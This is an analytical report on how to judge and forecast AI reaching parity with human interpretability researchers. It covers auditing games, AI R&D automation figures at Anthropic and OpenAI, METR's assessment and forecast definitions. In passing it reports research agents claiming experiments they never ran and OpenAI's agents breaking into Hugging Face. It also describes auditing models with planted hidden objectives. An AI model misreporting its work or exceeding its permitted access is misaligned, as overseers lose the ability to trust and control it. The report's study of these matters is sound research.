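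AuditBench also showed that agents can fail even with good tools. Some tools reliably produced evidence of the hidden behaviour, but the agents often used them only five to ten times, followed false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

Human interpretability researchers also have trouble producing useful results. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and cites an argument that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance. This lowers the standard AI has to meet to match human researchers. An agent in Anthropic's April 2026 safety study used an unexplained signal that was arguably more useful than many explanations.

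### Building tools and choosing questions

The best evidence that AI can build research tools comes from a related task, in which another of Anthropic's 2025 agents wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and Anthropic used several of the tests in its own safety work. Nobody reported how often tests written by people would have passed. In the circuit and feature studies, the agents mostly used software libraries and sparse autoencoders that people had already built, so these studies don't show whether AI could invent a new kind of tool.

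The evidence on whether AI can choose research questions well is weaker still, because people chose the question in all of these studies. Tan and colleagues supplied the concept, Khan and colleagues the circuit, and the auditing researchers the suspect model. Bai and colleagues gave their agents some open-ended questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm, but people supplied those too. A fair test would mean having an AI and several specialists each propose a year's projects, carrying out a random selection of them, and comparing the results, which would take more than a year.

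Interpretability groups have described how they use AI, but their accounts would fit a team in which AI did a tenth of the work as well as one in which it did nine tenths. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* reports that the company, which specialises in interpretability, had used agents to assist its research for several months, and discusses where they still fall short. According to ZenML's *AI Agents for Interpretability Research*, every researcher and engineer at Goodfire uses AI tools daily. At Google DeepMind, Engels and colleagues found that extremely simple agents can reliably find interesting differences in behaviour between models. Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models.

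### Why parity is hard to judge

Many tests of AI in interpretability rely on mechanisms or behaviours that researchers planted, because otherwise nobody knows the right answer for certain. Planted flaws may be unlike natural ones, and how hard they are to find depends on how the researchers planted them. In the original auditing game, having the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour produced information about the hidden objective in 11.4% of samples. The same technique produced almost nothing in the open copy of that model. An AI could therefore appear equal to human auditors on one model and far behind them on another with the same hidden objective.

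Natural mechanisms have no known right answer, so researchers usually grade against what human experts have published, which can be wrong. One paper had labelled an attention head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues' agent didn't find this pattern consistently. When the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Grading against the published label would have counted the agent's finding as an error, even though this check supported it.

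An explanation can also sound right, predict the examples that led to it, and still be false. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Human researchers took some time to find such problems in their own work. A panel comparing an AI's feature descriptions with a specialist's in 2023 might have rated them equal when both were wrong.

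Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that neural networks are much easier to understand than most of the field had thought, and estimated that in one model about 90% of neuron "poles", the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity, have one main job. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the reactions. An OpenAI employee wrote that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, while some interpretability researchers thought the work was fine. Mowshowitz's own view was between the two. Specialists who disagree this much about a colleague's result would probably disagree at least as much about whether an AI's result was good enough.

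The field's agenda also keeps changing. Researchers first hoped to match single neurons to concepts, turned to features around 2023, and had lost much of their confidence in features by 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Its *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* says the team now works more directly on safety problems and measures progress on tasks with testable results. It also says the team's skills transfer well outside traditional interpretability. If Cammarata is right, individual neurons may become important again. A question written today about finding features in a sparse autoencoder could resolve as yes in 2029, when few researchers may still do that work.

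### Four possible thresholds

Suppose the milestone is for AI to match the median interpretability specialist on whole projects without human help. A forecasting question needs an observable threshold as a proxy for that milestone. The threshold could produce a false positive, where AI passes it without having reached the milestone, or a false negative, where AI has reached the milestone but fails the threshold.

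The simplest threshold is for an AI to score at least as high as human experts on a task benchmark. Both Delphi and the agent have already met this threshold for feature descriptions by outscoring the experts. But many automated descriptions failed when people read them, so counting this as parity would be a false positive even for this narrow task.

A benchmark that compares every answer with one reference can also produce a false negative. When GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a Portuguese feature, it chose one that separated Portuguese perfectly from the other texts and steered the model slightly better than the experts' choice (88.8 against 85.0). But the feature responded weakly, so it got 4 out of 100 for prominence and 64 overall, compared with 95 for the experts' feature. For a researcher who only wanted the model to write in Portuguese, the two features would have worked about equally well.

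In a blind auditing contest, an AI and a group of specialists would investigate the same models without knowing what was hidden in them, and the AI would pass if it found at least as much as the specialists. The contest has a verifiable answer and resembles work that AI companies need. It could give a false positive, because AuditBench showed that the most successful approach may be to send a model many varied prompts, and an AI could do that without being able to explain any mechanism. Organisers could prevent this by also requiring the AI to identify the mechanism, but to check its answer they would need to know the true mechanism, and they often don't, even for a model they trained themselves.

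A contest produces false negatives mainly because it includes few models. If the AI and the specialists each had a 60% chance of solving any given model, independently, the AI would score lower than the specialists in about 41% of ten-model contests. More models would help, but each one takes the specialists days of work, and they can't reuse a model whose secret they know.

Blind expert review of papers comes closer to testing whole projects. An AI and a group of specialists would each write papers, and reviewers would rate them without knowing which were which. A persuasive paper with a hidden flaw, such as an ablation that was never run, could produce a false positive. The 51 failures that Bai and colleagues' experts missed suggest this is a serious risk, particularly as those experts had the code and most reviewers have little time to run it. Reviewers might also rate an AI's paper highly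 for a good question that a person had suggested.

Reviewers could produce a false negative if they held the AI's papers to a fixed standard instead of comparing them with human ones. Bai and colleagues examined 30 projects and found that over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and that human projects as well as AI ones had broken code. An AI whose papers were as good as the median specialist's would therefore probably fail if its work had to pass every check. Comparing the two sets of papers solves this problem, but the result then depends on reviewers who may disagree about what good interpretability research is.

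The last candidate is replacement, in which an interpretability team gives a member's work to an AI and carries on without that person. It is the only one of the four that covers the whole job, including choosing questions and informally helping colleagues. But it could give a false positive. A team might drop a post because it had abandoned a line of research, and let an AI keep the old experiments running. Or the remaining researchers might quietly take over the hard parts, such as reading transcripts that the AI's summary left out.

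A false negative is at least as likely. A company might keep all its interpretability researchers after AI had matched them because it wants a person to be accountable for declaring a model safe, or because researchers with AI get more done than AI alone. Replacement could then come years after parity, or never. A team could get an answer sooner by running a trial in which an AI does one member's job for six months while that person works elsewhere, but with a single team it would be hard to tell whether poor results were due to the AI or to bad luck.

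## Measurements of research work inside AI companies

Researchers who delegate work to an AI usually leave a record, such as the request, the AI's code, and colleagues' messages about the result. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures based on such records, and METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The figures describe real research, which benchmarks and auditing games can only imitate. But the companies mostly sort the work by type of task, and a forecast about interpretability requires data sorted by field.

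### A list of tasks and a scale for each

Both companies use Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks. Epoch AI created the list because the tasks in O\*NET, the American jobs database, were too broad. For example, the first task O\*NET lists for computer and information research scientists, the closest job, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's list has six phases, each divided into subcategories and then tasks. The phase for running training and tests, for example, includes monitoring runs, keeping clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that delivers finished models stable. Epoch AI's staff split a task when they thought AI might take over two parts of it at very different times. They also tried to divide work that needs research taste into smaller tasks, because people disagree about how well AI does that work.

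Each task gets an automation level from 0 to 5, often written AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
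| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the output |
| 5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The scale describes who does the work but does not compare AI's performance with humans'. A rating of 5 for every interpretability task would therefore show that the field had reached a milestone defined by AI use, but would be only indirect evidence that AI matches human researchers.

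Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of model development but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would appear in several stages. Research fields cause the same problem, since interpretability work falls under nearly every task on the list and is mixed with other teams' work. To separate out interpretability work, a company would have to label every piece of work by both task and field.

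Epoch AI's warning that AI might advance research in ways unlike any human workflow also applies to interpretability. Instead of forming hypotheses, an AI might disable every combination of components it had enough compute to test. The task of forming a hypothesis would then stay at level 0 even though the field had changed completely.

### What Claude's 26% covers

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to its own research and published the result in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and it did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured. Roughly two thirds of the work was therefore at level 3, where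 people still make the decisions.

Anthropic's description of level 5 seems stricter than Epoch AI's. According to Mint's summary, the AI would have to identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. On Epoch AI's scale, a single task such as monitoring a training run could reach level 5 even if people had decided what to train and why.

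Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which miss some of the work. If two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a method, there may be no record of their decision, while all the code an AI wrote for that method is on file. The index could therefore overstate AI's share of the work.

Any figure for a share of work also depends on how the work is weighted. Suppose an interpretability researcher gives Claude 30 small coding jobs in a week and spends most of the week deciding which of two explanations to believe. Claude led 30 of the week's 31 tasks, or 97%, but only a small share of the work if it is weighted by the researcher's hours.

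The results also depend on who or what assigns the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model rating records of its own work could mistake a confident summary for a finished task, and research agents sometimes report experiments they never ran.

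Even if the 26% is accurate, we can infer almost nothing about interpretability from it. If interpretability makes up 5% of the measured work, Claude could lead all of that 5% or do no more than assist with it. Only the 0% for fully autonomous work applies to each field separately. If that figure is accurate and the measured work included interpretability, then interpretability at Anthropic wasn't fully autonomous in August, and a question about whether it was would resolve as no.

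Anthropic published one measurement that comes closer to describing a single field. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI research and about 12% of the compute used for research driven by AI. Large training runs may explain much of the difference, because they use a great deal of compute whoever starts them. Safety researchers might also hand over more of their experiments to AI than their colleagues do. Business Today adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on compute.

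Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated the index's rapid growth to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to near-full automation by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the curve. If the share was exactly 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 51% the following February. An S-shaped curve, in which the odds multiply by the same factor every six months, reaches 92% by then, but neither curve can show which fields will be automated last.

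### What an average can hide

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues raise a more serious problem with company-wide shares in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). They work at Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, and they worry that companies may hand over research to AI without outsiders noticing. People may still be involved in most of a company's work on average while AI leads every task in one line of research. The average would conceal that this line was close to automatic, along with the risks that follow.

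The same overall share of AI-led tasks can be spread across lines of research in very different ways. Suppose a company has 20 lines of research with ten tasks each, all of equal weight, and AI leads 52 of the 200 tasks, or 26%. It might lead two or three tasks in every line, or all ten tasks in five lines and only two tasks in total across the other 15. In the second case, interpretability could be among the five or the 15.

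Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report the automation level for each category of task and flag any line of research in which every task is at level 4 or above. They note that Anthropic currently publishes levels only as overall shares, while OpenAI publishes success rates by category but no levels. The flag would be much more useful than a finer breakdown by task to someone making forecasts about interpretability, because a line of research belongs to a particular field.

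Such a flag would still need careful reading, because some lines of interpretability research are narrow and repetitive. For example, automated pipelines already handle the whole process of describing features, and a company that counted this as a line of research would raise the flag even though many of the descriptions are poor. A field-wide milestone would need flags across most of interpretability's lines, including those that begin with a vague question. At Level 4, people also still supervise and approve the work, so a flag couldn't by itself show that AI did it unaided.

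The same limit applies to how Pistillo and colleagues interpret the 26%. In their summary, they take it to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments. An AI that leads a task decides many details, but a person chose the task and approves the result. Later in the paper, they say that companies have handed over decision-making less than any other function, and that people still set the broad directions and control the most consequential approvals.

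### Success rates by kind of task

OpenAI measures whether its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. Agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely by kind of work. The figures below, which cover both broad categories and single kinds of task, come from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

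| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The 58% success rate for analysis, which looks like the row closest to interpretability, is consistent with very different success rates for interpretability. If interpretability researchers make a tenth of the analysis requests, the overall rate would be 58% whether agents succeed on 22% of those requests and 62% of the rest, or on 85% of those requests and 55% of the rest. A forecaster who used 58% for interpretability could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the rate.

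The overall rise from 23% to 46% may not accurately measure how much the agents improved, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, as OpenAI pointed out, according to Infobae. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, and agents always succeeded at 79% of the first and 25% of the second. If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall rate would rise from 36% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers may also have begun to delegate harder work as the agents got better, in which case the published rise would understate the improvement.

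In September OpenAI sorted the text its agents had produced since January into Epoch AI's categories and found that the mix had changed. In January most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction. The amount of text is a poor measure of importance, though, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence while code can run to a thousand pages. Planning would look small on this measure even if agents did a good deal of it.

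In its September account, OpenAI also explains how it produced an earlier set of success rates. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers wanted, and the company left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. It also left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. These precautions are sensible for a large organisation, but they would leave interpretability almost entirely out of the results. A team of twenty could never supply 50 users. Its outcomes would also be uncertain more often, because it may take months to learn whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is true. Removing the uncertain cases would tend to leave the easy ones.

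OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so an average per researcher includes work that few outsiders would call research.

Some of the clearest evidence of AI replacing human work at OpenAI concerns a small job, helping colleagues whose experiments have broken. Several teams used to hold office hours for this, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. AI seems to have largely taken over this service. A company could look for similar changes in an interpretability team, for example by checking whether researchers still ask colleagues to review their experiments.

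### How much researchers would give up to keep AI

OpenAI's usage figures have risen even faster than its success rates. Until June, its agents' total running time was less than the working time of its research staff. It was 3.1 times as much by mid-August and 5.7 times as much by October. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These figures show that people find the agents useful, but they also include the agents' failed attempts.

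A survey of 101 members of OpenAI's research staff came closer to measuring value by asking what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute.

The question resembles Cotra's definition of parity, in which removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. By that standard, parity would need an answer near 100%, so 40% is well short. The survey asked about a hypothetical trade, and three months may be too short for a team to feel the loss of people who set its direction. Even so, a company could ask its interpretability team alone the same question every six months with very little effort. The answers would track Cotra's parity for that field, but they would not measure whether AI equals the median specialist.

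### Which teams got their ideas from AI

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from, and the answers differed between teams. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pre-training (a model's initial training) credited people with all the ideas they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

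For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. This is one of the few published comparisons between areas of research, and it gives a little support to the view that AI will contribute original ideas to LLM development before it does so in safety research. The evidence is thin because the researchers were judging the origin of their own ideas, the two models came out only about two months apart, and post-training is itself part of LLM development. Safety monitoring also differs from interpretability, although both involve deciding what a model's behaviour means.

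Staff generally said that people were still better at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. TechRadar also reports that work that looked finished often contained mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. One pre-training researcher was confident that they could judge which ideas deserve attention better than the agents could, but not that this would last long.

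### Faster progress at Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR started from the results of research rather than the tasks involved. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, compute figures, staff surveys and the company's own analyses, and conducted about 15 interviews. It takes no payment for such work, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the companies it works with have given it access to models and free use of them.

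The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, without the most recent internal models, was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

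METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within a year, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

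OpenAI has published results from its internal version of Epoch AI's index, which show leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's version shows a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two periods overlap and the data may differ, so the ratio between these rates doesn't measure acceleration and can't be used to check similar figures.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. Those using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* in The Indian Express. If that means they work 12 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress is almost three times as fast, compared with the 1.9 times that METR measured. Part of the gap exists because METR's baseline comes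 from a period when staff already had some help from AI. The rest may be due to the formula or to employees overestimating their gains. The figure of 12 came from informal Slack polls and interviews, which METR considers hard to interpret.

METR was also told that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The assessment is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up LLM development, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI has matched the people who do it.

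The index is even weaker for interpretability, because it can rise without anyone understanding the models better. The same is true of the benchmarks in Cotra's test for full automation.

The public also can't check most of the reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates of the acceleration. NDTV also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much compute Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through. That check might have produced a second figure for something like a single field.

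McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

### Measurements that companies could report for one field

Much of the data for an interpretability milestone probably exists already. The records METR saw included surveys of uplift by team and counts of code for some research teams. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics and is a useful starting point for deciding which measurements to publish by field. It recommends evaluations and staff surveys as easier alternatives to randomised trials for comparing safety research with capabilities research. Three other metrics, on researchers' time, headcount and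 compute, could also be divided by team.

| Metric | Version for interpretability | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research evaluations | Scores on interpretability tasks only | Whether the tasks represent the field |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and people with AI | The same, with interpretability specialists | How typical the specialists and tasks are |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Answers from the interpretability team | Whether people judge their own productivity correctly |
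| How researchers spend their time | Hours spent choosing questions, running experiments and checking AI's work | Whether AI could do the remaining work |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | The same for interpretability | Why the numbers changed |
| How compute is used | Compute for interpretability | Whether people or AI directed the experiments |

Most of the other eight metrics concern the whole company or how well people oversee AI. For instance, the share of research spending that goes to compute could rise because of one huge training run unrelated to interpretability.

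The trials would be the best evidence of parity because they are the only metric in the table that always includes a human comparison group. The three-group version can also show whether people still add anything. If specialists working with AI did no better than AI alone on whole interpretability projects, the specialists' contribution would have become hard to detect. Chan and colleagues warn that the result depends on how people and AI work together, and that long, ambiguous projects tend to favour collaboration. They also list interpretability among the areas that need more evaluations.

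Surveys are easy to run, but METR's experience suggests caution. In a survey it published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made work three times as fast. The median estimate of how much AI had multiplied the work's value was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, and METR gives tentative reasons to think that even these value estimates are too high. In the same month, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research, and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about overall risk. Among other things, METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing, and its insufficiently detailed questions. A survey of a single interpretability team would have an even smaller sample, and in a team of eight it would be hard to keep answers anonymous.

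Headcount can be a misleading measure of automation. Chan and colleagues suggest that a fall in the number of researchers could indicate more automation. But at OpenAI, the weeks of work that people devoted to safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase in any of its major research areas. The increase came from new staff and transfers from other work, and growth picked up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Over much of the same period, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks roughly doubled, yet automation of safety research would have seemed to be declining if measured by headcount alone.

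Records of how researchers spend their time would help explain such a rise. If the additional people mostly read agents' output, AI would have taken over much of the old work and created a need for checking, whereas AI would have changed much less if they mostly designed experiments.

Anthropic also has less reason for secrecy about interpretability than about the rest of its research. A breakdown of what is speeding up pre-training could help a rival build a stronger model. The share of interpretability projects in which Claude chose the question would help a rival very little, and it is one of the numbers a resolver would most need.

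## How surveys and forecasts change with the definition

Company records describe work that AI has already done, while dates for future milestones come from people's judgement. Rewording a milestone can change the estimated dates by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at machine-learning conferences. They asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median answers, which AI Futures Project cites in its December 2025 post, were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The date for occupations was 69 years later, even though an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

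Grace and colleagues considered several explanations but couldn't tell which was right. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task". Some may have given the date when employers would replace people, although both questions were about what would be feasible. The occupations question also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and thinking through a real job may make full automation seem further off. People also gave very different answers when asked for a probability for a stated year than when asked for a year for a stated probability.

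AI researcher was also on the list of jobs. Respondents' dates for automation ranged from years to centuries, but Owen (2024) points out in *Automation of AI R&D* that they agreed more on the ranking. They considered AI research one of the harder occupations to automate fully.

Owen also used the tasks question to date the automation of AI research. He reports that over half of the respondents gave at least even odds that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. (The AI Futures Project's date differs by three years, probably because it summarised the answers differently.) The inference is sound, because "every task" includes an AI researcher's tasks. But "every occupation" also includes AI researcher, so the same reasoning would give 2116 from the occupations question. For this reason, Owen warns that the forecasts don't seem robust. A general milestone can give only a latest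 date for a field it covers, and the two questions give dates about 70 years apart.

### Shorter forecasts, similar ratios

Many forecasters now expect these milestones within a few years, so changing the definition usually moves their dates by years rather than decades. But in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for people with such short forecasts, changing the definition of powerful AI "can easily double or triple" the median wait.

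Her dates from early 2026 support this. She expected AI research to reach adequacy, the first of her three thresholds, within about two years. She expected parity, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, after about four years, and supremacy after up to five. Changing the domain from AI research to AI production adds more time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production, which was about six years away. In the AI Impacts survey, the waits were 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations, a ratio of almost four.

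Some changes of definition matter much less. In the same post, Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that AI research would reach parity by the end of 2028. He gave 26% for full automation, which he defined as the point when dismissing everyone would slow research by only about 5%. Full automation is a far stricter condition, but he evidently expected it to follow soon after parity. A forecaster who expected slow progress after parity would give the two milestones very different probabilities.

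Ratios can also exaggerate a disagreement. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that the ratio between the waiting times Lifland and Kokotajlo forecast had been growing. Lifland replied that if one of them expected an event in one day and the other in ten, their forecasts would differ by a factor of ten but would call for much the same action. He didn't think the difference in years was the right measure either, because a one-year gap matters more when the event is close.

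### From coding to expertise in everything

The forecasts below, all from the first months of 2026, show how much later the same person expected a broader milestone to arrive.

| Forecaster | Narrower milestone | Broader milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Parity in AI research, early 2030 | Parity in AI production, mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research, early 2031 | Top-expert-dominating AI, about mid-2034 |
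| Kokotajlo | Automated coder, mid-2028 | Top-expert-dominating AI, about mid-2029 |
| Lifland | Automated coder, mid-2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI, about mid-2033 |

The dates for the automated coder come from AI Futures Project's April update. The two dates in the bottom right are less exact. A reader estimated Kokotajlo's from a chart, and AI Futures Project confirmed the estimate in the comments. Lifland's was January 2035 before the group shifted its medians earlier by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates differ by two years for coding and by about four years for expertise in everything, even though both used the same definitions and the same model with different settings.

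Subtracting one median date from another overstates the expected delay between two milestones, as Greenblatt explains. His medians for parity in AI research and for top-expert-dominating AI were about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was 1.75 years. Part of the difference arose because the 1.75-year figure assumes parity before 2035, and he expects early parity to go with fast progress afterwards. The rest arose because each forecast includes some chance of a very long wait.

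Subtracting the median forecasts for two milestones can misstate the median delay between them. Suppose parity in interpretability is equally likely to arrive in one, three or eight years, and in each case parity in all of AI research is equally likely to follow one, two or six years later. The median wait for parity in interpretability is three years, and the median further delay is two. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 9, 10 and 14 years, so the median wait for parity in all of AI research is seven years. Subtracting the median waits gives a delay of four years, twice the true median. A survey can avoid this error by asking forecasters for the delay directly.

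### Dates that move while the words stay the same

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, and they gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of the model.

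They estimated the date for the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Their main model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's findings. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads gave late 2027. Staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The estimates therefore differed by more than a year under the same definition. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the group's conclusion in *Quickly, There's No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

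A forecaster can also keep the wording of a milestone but change the measurement used to forecast it. Until August, the AI Futures Project forecast the automated coder by guessing what time horizon such a system would have. Kokotajlo had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability. In April, after seeing how impressive Claude Opus 4.6 was, he lowered this to one year. In its August update, the project said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to the milestone. It added two other methods and gave the most weight to estimates of coding uplift.

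Assumptions about the trend can matter even more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa criticised the December 2025 version of the model for depending too heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. Changing that one setting could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine the setting precisely.

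Forecasts also depend on whether they allow for governments slowing AI down. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary material implied that its dates did allow for a slowdown, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. The dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who accepts the rest of the forecast would therefore still need to add time for laws, pauses and caution to predict the calendar date of a milestone.

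### What parity would change

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen next if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. The experts had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and the superforecasters had earned that title through accurate predictions in forecasting competitions.

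The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. The increase from an older model to a newer one is how many times as much compute developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt. For example, if the newer model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, the increase is fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024.

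This is more demanding than it may sound, because the increases multiply. If effective compute had grown tenfold in each of those six years (an invented figure), it would have grown a millionfold in all. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year. The definition also relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge, by economic value, when two very different models are equally good.

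Participants first estimated the chance of this acceleration with no conditions, then supposed that AI had passed various tests of research ability.

| What participants supposed | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI exceeds human performance on RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
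| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Much lower for some |

Any of the last three rows could appear in a headline as "AI matches top researchers", but they led to very different forecasts. RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to beat the human scores by 2027. One participant also suspected that developers would train their models for the test, even if unintentionally. A finding that AI could replace researchers had a much larger effect on the experts' forecasts, possibly because it covers the whole job.

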